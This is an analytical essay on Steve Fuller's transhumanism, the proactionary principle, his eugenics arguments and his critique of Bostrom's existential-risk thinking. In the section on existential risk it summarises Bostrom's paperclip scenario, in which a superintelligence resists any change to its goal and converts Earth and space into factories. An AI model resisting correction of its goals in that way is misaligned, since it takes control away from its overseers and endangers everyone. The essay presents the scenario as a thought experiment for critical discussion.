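# Steve Fuller on transhumanism, risk-taking and existential risk

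## Who Steve Fuller is and what he means by Humanity 2.0

Steve Fuller (born 1959) is an American philosopher and sociologist of science at the University of Warwick. He became known for his work on social epistemology, the study of how societies produce knowledge and how they should. He has since defended transhumanism, the view that humans should use science and technology to extend their abilities well beyond present biological limits. Fuller thinks that taking risks is what sets humans apart from other animals. This puts him at odds with the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restraint even before anyone has proved it. For the same reason, he disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term "existential risk" for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

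Fuller studied history and sociology at Columbia University and then history and philosophy of science at Cambridge and Pittsburgh, according to the London Interdisciplinary School's page *Steve Fuller*. He founded the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987 and published a book of the same name in 1988. He has been a professor at Warwick since 1999, and since 2011 he has held a chair there named after Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who coined the word "sociology". The University of Warwick's notice *Professor Steve Fuller appointed to Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology* describes Comte's project as very much like today's social epistemology.

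### From organising knowledge to redesigning the knower

Fuller (2015), in *Knowledge*, defines social epistemology as "the normative study of knowledge as a product of social organization". In the 1980s, sociologists of science described how scientists reach agreement but mostly declined to judge the result. Philosophers of science did judge, but they tended to focus on how individuals come to know the world. Fuller's project is normative because he wanted to use the sociologists' findings to decide how a society should organise its inquiry.

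William Lynch, who has followed and criticised the programme almost from its beginning, reconstructs its early argument in *Social Epistemology Transformed* (Lynch 2016). A society cannot simply maximise truth, because there is no single thing to maximise, only different ways of organising research, each with its own advantages and drawbacks. Somebody has to choose among them, and a philosopher who stays out of the choice leaves it to historical accident or to elites. By about 2000 Fuller had moved towards a populist answer, in which the public would have much more say over how research money is spent.

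Fuller dislikes deference throughout this work. In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, Fuller (2016) calls expert knowledge a necessary evil, "the more necessary, the more evil", because it discourages people from solving their problems with their own resources. He wants teaching and technology to spread expert knowledge so that people depend less on experts.

From there, Fuller's path to transhumanism begins with access to knowledge. In *The Art of Being Human*, Fuller (2012) argues that science is universal only if anyone can, in principle, learn what another person knows. If only certain kinds of people can know something, they can charge everyone else for it, which he calls a form of rent. He extends the argument beyond humans with the philosopher Karl Popper's image of the last library left standing after a nuclear war. Thinking beings of any origin who found the library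 could build a civilisation from its books, so scientific knowledge is not tied to the present human body.

From 2006 to 2009 Fuller was the UK partner in a European Union project on the politics of "converging technologies", a research agenda that combines nanotechnology, biotechnology, information science and cognitive science to enhance human beings. Virtual Futures' *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, a report of a talk he gave in 2011, traces his interest in transhumanism to that project. If such technologies can change how long people live and how well they think, then knowers themselves become something a society can organise well or badly, like its universities and research budgets, and a theory of knowledge that gives advice must say what knowers should become.

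In *Fuller's social epistemology and epistemic agency*, Remedios and Dusek (2018) describe this knower as "ontologically open", meaning that what kind of being it is remains unsettled, and enhancement could even leave it without a body. They contrast it with the knower of mainstream analytic philosophy, a human being who holds beliefs and does not construct reality in the course of knowing it.

The argument so far shows that a theory of knowledge cannot take the knower's make-up for granted once people can alter it. But it doesn't follow that they ought to alter it, since a theory that covers the options might still support leaving people as they are. Fuller fills this gap with an account of what "human" means and with a theology.

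### "Human" as something to achieve

Fuller set out the account at length in *Humanity 2.0* (2011). According to Francis Remedios's review in the LSE Review of Books, the book argues that humanity suffers from a kind of bipolar disorder, torn between its animal nature and its search for a way beyond nature. Fuller identifies humanity with that search. The search consists of large collective projects, such as Christianity, the university and the state, through which people resist natural selection and sometimes reverse its effects. Redistribution of wealth by the state is essential to it. "Humanity 2.0" is his name for what the search becomes when biology, computing and other technology make it possible to redesign human nature.

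Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson's *On a Study of Steve Fuller* (2018) says that Fuller treats being human as an achievement, a status that members of *Homo sapiens* can earn or fail to earn, and that many fail. Malapi-Nelson considers one sentence by Remedios and Dusek a pillar of the whole framework: "For Fuller, humanity would continue if homo sapiens end." If the status depends on what a being can do, a machine or a redesigned organism could hold it, and a living person could lack it. Yet in a discussion of Immanuel Kant, Fuller speaks of the fundamental equality of all people and offers a common God or a common species as the basis for it. If humanity is an achievement, a common species cannot be that basis, so the case for equality depends heavily on a common God.

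*The Art of Being Human* contains a more technical argument for treating the word as open, based on a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green before a given date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so we cannot decide from the evidence alone which word to use in predictions. Goodman preferred "green" because it is more established. Fuller finds that too conservative. He says great scientific advances often show that people had misunderstood the past all along, as Newton showed of Aristotle.

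Now apply this to "human". Everyone to whom the word has applied so far has belonged to one biological species, and that species has had distinctive powers of reasoning and self-reflection. Past usage fits two different futures:

- The word follows the species and its evolutionary descendants, even if natural selection strips them of those mental powers.
- The word follows the mental powers, even if preserving them means moving from carbon to silicon.

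Fuller connects the biological future with Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, and the silicon one with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Between them he places eugenics, which sought to extend human mental traits by intervening in reproduction. As a test, he asks whether Newton or Goethe, shown these successors, would accept them as intellectual offspring. If not, we can disown Newton and Goethe as ancestors, admit that there are now two humanities, or stop using the word "humanity".

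Goodman's puzzle shows that a word's history does not settle its future use, but it gives no reason to follow the mental powers over the body, or over family ties and mutual care. Fuller's choice of judges also biases the test, because Newton, if asked who his heirs are, would probably answer in terms of physics. *The Art of Being Human* ends by calling for education in all three possibilities, so that market forces do not decide among them, but it does not choose one itself. An early reviewer of *Humanity 2.0*, writing in 2011, likewise found no specific thesis in the book and took its purpose to be provocation.

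Fuller is less reticent in his talks. He told the Virtual Futures audience that posthumanism is a "species egalitarian view" that respects life but gives no special respect to the qualities that distinguish humans from other living things. "There is no humanity 2.0 in this picture, there's just post-humanity," he said. Transhumanism, by contrast, keeps the old belief in human privilege and adds new means. Fuller credits the biologist Julian Huxley with its central idea, that one organism has come to understand evolution and can now take control of it. Fuller's usage can mislead because he treats transhumanism and posthumanism as opposing views, while other writers, including Lynch, call the condition that transhumanists hope to reach "posthuman".

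*Humanity 2.0* is the first book in a trilogy. In *Prof. Steve Fuller on Transhumanism*, the podcast host known as Socrates (2019) lists the other volumes as *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) and *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Fuller wrote the last with Veronika Lipinska, and it defends the proactionary principle, under which innovation is allowed by default and risk counts as an opportunity.

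### The image of God

Fuller's reason for preferring transhumanism comes from the Book of Genesis, which says that God made humans in his own image. Fuller takes this verse more literally than most churchgoers do. Remedios explains that the background is a disagreement in medieval theology. Thomas Aquinas held that God differs from humans in kind, so words such as "wise" apply to the two only by analogy. John Duns Scotus thought the words mean the same in both cases and the difference is one of degree. Fuller sides with Scotus. If the difference is one of degree, humans can reduce it, and in Fuller's view they do so through science, because discovering the laws of nature means thinking some of God's thoughts.

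He supports this with an argument about science. Natural selection favours creatures that cope with their surroundings, but physics describes the whole universe, including places nobody could experience, such as the centre of a black hole, and this knowledge has no obvious survival value. Fuller concludes that the pursuit and success of science make sense only if we assume that a mind like ours made the world.

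Fuller (2014) recounts in *Science Without Expertise* that the defence in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, the landmark US case on intelligent design, recruited him as an expert witness in 2005. He supported teaching in schools that a designing mind lies behind living things. The judge ruled that intelligent design was not science. Fuller says his theological concerns became prominent in his work through his part in the controversy.

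The image of God brings with it theodicy, the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with the existence of evil. Fuller follows the philosopher Leibniz, for whom apparent evil reflects human ignorance of the larger plan. Evil then becomes a kind of error that people can learn from. They can try to prevent an error or let it happen and make use of it, and ordinary learning alternates between the two. If history leads towards complete knowledge, and errors are how humanity gets there, then every past harm has served a purpose. Fuller draws this conclusion in *Knowledge*, as quoted by Lynch: "total knowledge will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it".

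The practical advice in *Humanity 2.0* is to "suffer smart". One of Fuller's models is Robert McNamara, who ran the US Defense Department during the Vietnam War and later, as president of the World Bank, lent money to poor countries. Remedios points out that many of those countries could not repay the loans, which makes McNamara an odd example of evil turned to good. A hostile review on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0*, quotes a passage in which Fuller finds the history of eugenics relevant because it teaches us to regard people as "a means for the production of benefits". The reviewer's comparisons with fascism go further than that passage does, but the passage makes it plain that Fuller's theodicy treats people whose suffering is a useful error as means to a benefit.

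### Lynch's objection and Fuller's reply

Lynch believes that Fuller has abandoned the best of his early work. Fuller originally treated knowledge as something that embodied people produce in particular societies, and rejected the idea that it could exist apart from bodies. His second book looked to evolutionary biology for a science of science. He now treats the body as an obstacle. He also used to weigh the costs and benefits of different ways of organising research. Lynch says he now applies this economic reasoning on a cosmic scale, where no present cost can ever be decisive.

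The moral part of Lynch's objection is that bold experimentation would cause many people to suffer poisoning, ill health or mental derangement so that a select few could become Humanity 2.0, while protections for the environment and other species fell away. He compares Fuller to a Leninist who accepts harm now for the sake of a future good. He argues that a theodicy of this kind can excuse any amount of suffering.

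Lynch also denies that science needs a divine explanation. Humans evolved their mental capacities for other reasons and came to use them for science through culture, which has its own evolution. Darwin was not pessimistic about human power over nature, either. His work with pigeons persuaded him that breeders could produce true novelties, whereas his predecessors had thought that fixed natural types set a limit. Lynch therefore wants a social epistemology that is based on evolutionary science, takes account of people's bodies and societies, and treats risk in an ecological and precautionary way. The practical half of his alternative is undeveloped, since he says much more about how science could have evolved than about how a precautionary body would choose between two lines of research.

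Fuller's reply is good-humoured and concedes a lot. He accepts Lynch's account of his career but denies there was a break in it. He says the 1988 book already distinguished between treating error as an active adversary and treating it as a deficit to be made up, and that his theodicy grew from this distinction. The distinction is a weak basis for such a sweeping doctrine, because an early interest in how people handle error does not commit anyone to the view that the final result redeems all suffering.

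Fuller hardly retreats on the moral charge. In the Reformed Christian tradition he draws on, compassion is not a virtue in itself, and it can do harm when it gives people a false sense of security. He admits that eugenics has an ugly history but calls it "the direction of normative travel". He describes human progress as a "bold hypothesis" in Popper's sense, which people test by taking ever greater risks. He argues that the longer humanity beats the odds, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing. Survival is weak evidence for that, since a species that had just been lucky would have the same record.

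Near the end of the essay, Fuller comes close to Lynch's worry about who suffers the harm. He writes that when a person's vulnerability mainly benefits someone else, that other party can exploit the person, as a Mafia don or a capitalist employer does. He applies this idea to Google and its users, but not to the people who would suffer the harms of experiments in human enhancement, where it would weaken his argument.

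Lynch renewed his criticism in *After the Gold Rush*. Remedios and Dusek (2018) answered in *Response to Lynch* that he misreads Fuller on knowledge and misdirects his attack on the turn to agency. In 2021 Fuller rejected Lynch's proposal to mix Marx and Darwin but still called him a fellow traveller.

### Transhumanism without the theology

Many of Fuller's readers do not believe in the God of Genesis. Times Higher Education's review of *Humanity 2.0* (2012) predicted that the book would fail to convince agnostics and complained that it considers only techno-scientific progress. Fuller offers an answer of sorts in *Knowledge*, which opens with the words "Humans are gods in the making". He adds at once that this holds even if no deity is guiding the process, because humans stand out among animals by acting as if the divine had touched them. An atheist can accept that as a description of how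 some people behave, but it is doubtful as an account of what drives scientists. Remedios observes that many Western scientists have no such motive and that their colleagues in China and India did not grow up as Christians.

Parts of Fuller's case do not depend on belief in God. The argument that "human" could apply to beings with other bodies comes from Goodman and Popper, and an unbeliever can judge it on its merits. Lynch's by-product theory offers a secular solution to the puzzle about science and survival. Fuller considers a version of that theory in *The Art of Being Human*, where he warns that such a by-product might eventually destroy the species.

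The justification of suffering fails without a plan, or some other guarantee that history ends in total knowledge. A failed experiment may then be only a loss, and a benefit to later generations does not compensate the people it harmed. Someone who knowingly volunteers for a dangerous enhancement can defend the choice without a theodicy. But when the danger falls on others, a secular transhumanist has to estimate the likely gains and losses and say who will receive each. Fuller set out to do this kind of accounting in his social epistemology in 1988.

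## How the proactionary principle works

The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska, from Warwick's law department, adopted it but gave it a different justification and added a large role for the state.

### Precaution and More's alternative

The precautionary principle has no official wording. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, quotes two influential versions that differ a good deal in strength:

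- Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- Under the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity.

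More's own principle came out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. He treats the freedom to innovate as the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Decision makers must weigh the benefits lost through a restriction, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. They may restrict an activity only if the possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, and the restriction must be proportionate. When a technology does cause damage, More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. He appeals to common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause according to how foreseeable the risk was.

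More complains that supporters of precaution imagine the worst that could follow from a new technology and assume that nothing bad will follow from refusing it. But a ban that slows economic growth can damage health by lowering living standards. This is a fair objection to the strictest version he cites, which would forbid any new technology until science had proved it harmless. It has less force against the Rio wording, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting its costs. A regulator who follows Rio and one who follows More might well agree when the odds of harm are known. They differ when the odds are unknown, because Rio allows action against a serious threat that nobody can yet quantify, while More wants a significant probability first.

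### What Fuller changes

Like More, Fuller puts the burden of proof on supporters of precaution. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about the book, he says the proactionary principle should govern innovation in general, with precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters have to justify case by case. He considers this roughly the opposite of how European Union law combines the two.

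Fuller's reasons differ from More's, though. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) credits More with the idea that calculated risk-taking raises *Homo sapiens* above other creatures, but More does not claim this in his 2005 text, where he defends innovation as a freedom and for what it does for human welfare. For More, a failed experiment is a loss to weigh against benefits elsewhere, but for Fuller it is also an exercise of the capacity that makes us human.

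Fuller compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes, keeps losses bearable and looks for clues about the next bet. Yet in *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, Fuller (2012) describes proactionaries as happy for the population to grow indefinitely as a series of experiments in living, "regardless of outcomes". This conflicts with the comparison, because a gambler has to track outcomes to know whether the losses are bearable.

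Fuller also argues that laboratory experiments, simulations and clinical trials give only a map of what might happen, and that only the real world can properly test technologies that combine several sciences. He is right that a small trial can miss rare or slow effects. But a well-designed trial has a comparison group and a stopping point. A general release may have neither, and can then do more damage while making the cause harder to identify.

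Fuller's other big change is to the role of government. Max More relies on free individuals and leaves injuries to the courts, whereas Fuller wants the state to act like "a venture capitalist writ large" and encourage people to go beyond present norms.

### From politics to the manifesto

Fuller and Lipinska's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) begins by tracing the political Right and Left to a dispute in revolutionary France. The Right held that the past should dictate the future unless someone proves otherwise, and the Left disagreed. On that basis, Fuller and Lipinska call precaution the "New Right" and proaction the "New Left". Goodman's puzzle about "grue" returns here as a political question about which parts of the past are worth carrying forward. The second chapter presents a theology in which humans learn to play God, and the third tries to recover "the science of eugenics".

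In the abstract of their chapter *Proactionary Biology*, Fuller and Lipinska (2014) explain why such a forward-looking book spends so long on the past. They want to use history to find moments when events could have gone differently, so that people can revisit the alternatives. They use "eugenics" to mean that humans should take responsibility for producing nature, including themselves, instead of leaving their own development to family descent.

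Fuller (2018), in *Progressive eugenics is hardly history*, explains that Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", wanted the state to remove inherited obstacles that stopped people from showing their potential. The state would have to decide "whether to change the person's environment or the person herself". Fuller says that the Holocaust and forced sterilisations gave eugenics its bad name. But he argues that people in welfare states have in a sense already accepted it, because those states took over its concern with life from cradle to grave. For him the open question is who decides, and he uses the word "bioliberalism" for the present tendency to leave matters of life and death to individuals.

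This stretches the word "eugenics" a long way. Eugenics became notorious for ranking people's heredity and for using compulsion, and a health service can treat everyone without ranking anyone's heredity. Someone can therefore support public health care and still reject Galton's programme.

The book does set limits on enhancement. "Yes, this is eugenics," Fuller and Lipinska write, as quoted in Scalambrino's review *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska* (2014). But they rule out both the old authoritarian version and a free market in designer babies, in which people could enhance themselves and their offspring as they wished. That leaves some form of public control over enhancement without an authoritarian state.

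Other passages are hard to fit within those limits. The bioethicist Carl Elliott quotes several in a review excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *A manifesto for playing god with human evolution*. According to these passages, proactionaries might seek long-term benefits for "survivors of a revolutionary regime", and many people may turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science". Elliott has picked the harshest lines, but the programme needs "mass surveillance and experimentation", so it requires much firmer protection for people who refuse.

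Children are a further difficulty, because nobody can volunteer before birth. Utopia or Dystopia's *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat*, a fairly sympathetic review by the blog's standards, praises the book as the most "morally anchored" of Fuller's works. But the reviewer finds almost nothing in it on parental rights or the protection of children, even though eugenics has historically been about reproduction.

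The authors also want people to treat their genes as capital. They worry that a company could patent genes taken from someone's body and shut that person out. They would accept gene patents but change who owns them. They propose "hedgenetics", a collective right to own genes that comes with a duty to look after them. The name comes from hedge funds, since owners would be protecting themselves against changes in the value of their genetic information. Scalambrino warns that a legislature could first make genes patentable and then never give people ownership. In the Breakthrough interview, however, Fuller describes a right that covers "one's genome" and makes the person who carries the genome responsible for it, which sounds more like individual property than a collective right.

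The legal chapter proposes that citizens should have a right, or even a duty, to take part in science. It criticizes the European Commission's policy of "responsible innovation", arguing that the policy makes officials worry about who will be harmed before they ask who will benefit. It also proposes that the welfare state teach people about the risks they already take.

The book ends with a "Proactionary Manifesto". Fuller admits in the interview that the principle has won little support so far, and says its supporters should stop promising convenience and instead appeal to courage.

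### A welfare state for risk-takers

In 2014 Fuller presented the political side of the programme to a centre-left audience in a handbook for the think tank Policy Network. He blames the welfare state's poor image on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their place in society would choose rules that protected them from a very bad fate. Fuller thinks this argument makes fear the basis for dealing with uncertainty. He would encourage everyone to adopt the entrepreneur's attitude and take risks comparable to those our ancestors took. He would also improve the monitoring of results and the compensation of people harmed.

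Fuller supports this with the history of the car. Cars polluted the air and cut people off from nature, but later generations came to prize speed and convenience, and catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws dealt with the worst effects. The example helps him less than he suggests, because those laws were restrictions, and people who died of bad air before the laws took effect had no chance to adapt their values.

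Like an insurer, Fuller's state pays after a loss. But he also says that proactionaries want a world where people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" and are recognized for doing what they could with their resources. Recognition would not cover the cost of anyone's care, and although Fuller prefers economic compensation, he does not say how much is adequate or who should fund it.

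Fuller discusses "seasteading" as a way to conduct experiments too risky for ordinary approval. In the Breakthrough Institute essay *The Proactionary Principle*, which has the same title as More's, he describes research ships that would float just outside the territorial waters of countries such as the United States. Vetted individuals would sign private contracts to conduct experiments or take part in them. Fuller adds that the project will meet its scientific aims only if all the results, good or bad, enter the public domain.

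That condition is valuable because companies have an obvious motive to publish successes and hide failures. Someone also has to enforce it. Regulators are the most likely candidates, but a ship can sail beyond their jurisdiction, and an injured volunteer may struggle to find a court that will hear a claim.

### One trial under three rules

To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose a company wants to test a memory implant on 1,000 volunteers. Its best estimate is that 600 will gain a benefit worth £50,000 each, 380 will notice nothing, and 20 will suffer permanent brain damage that costs £1 million each in care and lost earnings. The gains total £30 million and the losses £20 million. Suppose also that the courts make the company pay half the damages under More's rule, and that a public fund pays them all under Fuller's.

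| Rule | Decision | Who bears the £20 million loss | Who owns the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution (Wingspread) | No trial until the company shows the implant is safe | No one, but 600 people miss benefits worth £30 million | There is none |
| More | Trial, with proportionate limits | The company pays £10 million and the injured bear £10 million | The company, unless it publishes |
| Fuller | Trial, with state support | Taxpayers | The public |

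Precaution doesn't have to be as strict as it is in the Wingspread row. A regulator following Rio could allow a first stage with 50 volunteers. If the true injury rate is 2 per cent, that stage has about a 64 per cent chance of injuring at least one person, and would injure one on average. The regulator could then stop, having learned something with far fewer injuries. More's demand for proportion might lead him to the same design.

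Fuller's row depends on generous assumptions. He has not promised full compensation, and he applies the publication rule to offshore experiments, so extending it to every trial is a guess about what he would want. If a second company was planning the same trial, publishing the results could save another 20 people from brain damage. Taxpayers bear the financial loss, but the first 20 people still have to live with their injuries.

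### Who volunteers, and how much they know

The table doesn't show who the 1,000 volunteers are. If they need the money and the eventual customers are rich, one group takes the risk and another gets the better memory. Scalambrino reports that Elliott raises this objection by citing the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Abuses like that led to today's research rules. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, similarly argue that fossil fuel companies gain from acting early but don't bear the full burden of contamination.

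Fuller says the book compares the psychology of progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting others. This comparison makes the problem worse, because late recruits to a pyramid scheme usually lose money to the early ones.

The sociologist Matthew David and Dora Meredith, who worked on European research funding, question the quality of consent. Their *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative* objects that Fuller and Lipinska would let everyone steer research by investing money or their own biology, however unequal their information. Fuller partly accepts the standard behind this objection, since he measures progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people take on greater risks. But he applies it loosely. When Facebook manipulated the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions, he thought the problem was mainly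 rhetorical. He guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had promised them the findings. Even if he was right, the users had no chance to refuse.

On inequality, Fuller replies that the welfare state was always meant to reduce unearned advantage, not advantage as such. He worries more about people who choose to stay unenhanced and still want the dignity that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives them. He says we must watch what happens to them, but he offers no specific protection. David and Meredith credit the authors with trying to build fairness into transhumanism, since they see that markets and laboratories won't provide it. But they doubt the gene-ownership scheme, and ask why a group that holds its genes in common to keep companies out should call those genes intellectual property.

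They also doubt that precaution is holding research back, and point out that European funders already emphasise removing barriers to innovation. Fuller counters that much path-breaking research on humans and other mammals from before about 1980 would face serious objections from today's review boards. That may be true, but it doesn't show that scientists couldn't have learned the same things more safely. The Utopia or Dystopia reviewer answers that if weak rules sped up medicine, the Soviet Union and China should have led the world in it, but this ignores everything else that held those countries back. None of them measures the benefits and harms of precaution. Fuller concedes that adopting the precautionary principle "has not always proven bad".

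### Up-wing and down-wing

Fuller expects politics to realign around attitudes to risk. In his 2012 essay, he places traditionalists from the right with communitarians from the left at the precautionary pole, and libertarians with technocrats at the proactionary pole. He calls these poles "down" and "up" because the first group looks to the earth and the second to the heavens.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller traces the idea to the Iranian futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. FM-2030's 1973 book *Upwingers: A Futurist Manifesto* attacked both left and right for trying to improve life within the human predicament. Up-wingers would accept no predicament as permanent. Fuller and Lipinska turned this vision into a forecast about political coalitions.

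David and Meredith reply that the split is old, since romantic socialists such as William Morris disagreed with the technocratic Fabians. Promises of growth have also often weakened demands for redistribution. Up and down could replace left and right only if technology abolished scarcity. Fuller and Lipinska's concern for fair access supports this objection, because who pays for enhancement is a familiar left–right dispute.

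The media scholar Alexander Thomas is also sceptical. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), he calls it "spurious and simplistic" to treat up versus down as the only question for the future. But he uses the axis to criticise Big Tech and its ties to the US government in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an undated article whose web sources he last checked in late 2025. He argues that technology billionaires have used up-wing hopes to justify hierarchy and an escape from democratic control. His examples include the investor Peter Thiel and Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Some of the evidence is thin, including an anonymous memorandum about Musk. Thomas also quotes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, another reviewer of Fuller and Lipinska's book, who calls transhumanism "a philosophy of strong utopian tendencies". That description fits FM-2030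 better than Fuller, who tells his allies to expect harm and prepare to compensate for it.

Fuller expected libertarians to leave the traditionalists and join the technocrats of the left. If Thomas is right about the alliance between technology billionaires and Donald Trump's movement, the up-wing has joined the nationalist right instead, and Fuller's forecast was wrong on an important point.

Thomas places effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in the same up-wing camp. He says the movement's 2022 manifesto calls for a rush to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at all cognitive tasks, without oversight or regulation. Fuller's texts on the proactionary state predate the movement, so the comparison is not his. Fuller is also impatient with precaution, but he wants the state to invest in risk-taking and compensate people who are injured, and he would let regulators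 stop a project if they could make the case for stopping it.

Fuller distanced himself from Nick Land, a philosopher whom the e/acc supporter Marc Andreessen lists among his "patron saints". Fuller says Land would let global warming cull humanity, while he himself insists that humans are special and wants to give them more power. He is closest to the accelerationists on seasteading, where the purpose of the ship is to escape regulators.

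## Fuller's argument against existential-risk thinking

The state Fuller proposes would compensate people after an experiment goes wrong, which is possible only if there are survivors. Bostrom writes about disasters that would leave no survivors, or leave them unable to recover. Fuller criticised existential-risk thinking in two essays for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, on 4 September 2015 and 21 March 2016.

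### Bostrom's definition and the paperclip machine

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as anything that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or do drastic and lasting damage to its prospects. He contrasts such risks with global disasters that are horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a conventional world war. A collapse that people survive but never rebuild from still counts as existential.

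Bostrom's best-known example concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a well-meaning team mistakenly gives such a machine the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The machine resists any attempt to change that goal and, without hating humans, turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom argues that great intelligence can serve any goal, so the designers' choice of goal matters enormously.

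### Fuller's six claims

In the IEET essay of 2015, *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks*, Fuller calls Bostrom's concept "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". The IEET essay of 2016 extends the criticism and proposes an alternative. Together they make six claims:

- Bostrom treats risk only as a threat. He tries to prevent the worst and ignores what the upheaval might make possible, whereas the proactionary principle treats risk as an opportunity.
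- The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a doubter should believe in God, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. Fuller thinks the size of an existential disaster makes up, psychologically, for its low probability.
- Humans are too weak to build a weapon that would kill everybody, and strong enough to recover from the errors they make in the normal course of science.
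- A disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much likelier than one that kills all of it.
- The paperclip story keeps humans and machines apart. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" Fuller asks, since he expects the two to merge.
- The main existential risk is adaptive preference formation, a term from social psychology. People come to want whatever world they think most likely, because that makes them feel secure. Someone who expects to lose all privacy, for example, may decide that privacy never mattered.

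Fuller's argument depends heavily on his claim about weakness and strength, for which he offers no evidence. The claim is also strange coming from someone who calls humans "gods in the making", because a species on its way to godlike power should be able to build something that could kill it. The danger in the paperclip story comes from a machine that has surpassed human abilities, so the limits of human power don't determine how much damage it could do.

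Bostrom (2013) explains in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a very low estimate of extinction risk requires great confidence in the argument behind it, because even a good argument might be wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose Fuller's reasoning implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times the original figure.

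### Planning for the day after

Fuller would rather revive the approach of Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that advised the military. In Fuller's account, Kahn asked how humanity could rebuild after a thermonuclear war that killed 25 to 50 per cent of the world's population, and wanted people to develop the necessary technologies beforehand. Fuller considers this politically easier than trying to prevent the war, for instance through unilateral disarmament, and thinks the inventions would be useful even if the war never came.

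Fuller's main example is the internet, which he says the United States developed as a distributed communication network in case a nuclear attack took down the more centralised telephone system. The engineer Paul Baran did design such a network at RAND in the early 1960s. But the internet grew out of the Arpanet, whose builders mainly wanted researchers in different places to share scarce computers. The internet is therefore a poor example of planning for doomsday, though Fuller can still credit military spending, because the Defense Department paid for the Arpanet.

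In the 2015 essay, Fuller goes further, claiming that Kahn's projections provided grounds in the 1960s for promoting racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments. The idea was that radiation would cause more mutations, so people would have to tolerate more biological diversity. Fuller gives no evidence that campaigners for either cause had nuclear war in mind.

Fuller borrows the historian Alexander Gerschenkron's economic argument about the advantages of backwardness. A country that industrialises late can learn from its predecessors and skip some of their steps. Fuller thinks the survivors of a global catastrophe would have the same advantage over the civilisation that came before them.

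The comparison is only partly convincing. Late industrialisers could buy machines and borrow money from countries that were already rich, but after a global catastrophe there might be no such country. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom says that earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach. He also says that rebuilding would be easier if information about our technology survived, which recalls the library in Fuller's argument about knowledge.

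Fuller also borrows a distinction that the archaeologist Peter Bleed drew in a 1986 article on hunting weapons. A reliable artefact can withstand every stress its maker foresees, most of which never happen. A maintainable one is simpler, and its user can easily replace the parts that fail. A sealed electric pump might be reliable, while a hand pump that any village mechanic can mend is maintainable. Fuller prefers maintainable design because the worst disasters are the ones nobody foresees, such as harmful interactions between trends that are harmless separately. This reverses his position in the 2015 essay, which praised "overdesign", a quality he now associates with reliability.

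Fuller ends by proposing that social scientists present such scenarios to experts and lay people and ask what would be lost that is vital to the human condition. Governments could then support innovations that would recover or strengthen those things. This is the most practical idea in either essay, and trying it doesn't require accepting Fuller's view of extinction.

### Half of humanity or all of it

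Suppose one disaster would kill half of the world's 8 billion people and another would kill everyone. Suppose also, in line with Fuller's fourth claim, that the smaller disaster is 100 times more likely this century. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives lost through extinction is about 10 million billion, which assumes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years.

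| | Kills half | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| People left to rebuild | 4 billion | None |
| Assumed chance this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average deaths among people now alive | 400 million | 8 million |
| Average loss of future lives | None, if the survivors fully recover | 10 trillion |

If only people now alive count, Fuller is right to worry more about the smaller disaster, which kills 50 times as many people on average. If future people count equally, extinction is far worse, even though it is much less likely. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing 100 per cent was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Fuller does not answer this argument in either essay. He can't easily say that future people don't count, because his theodicy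 relies on future knowledge to justify present suffering. Extinction would leave that suffering unjustified, and it is the one loss that his seasoned gambler could not recover from.

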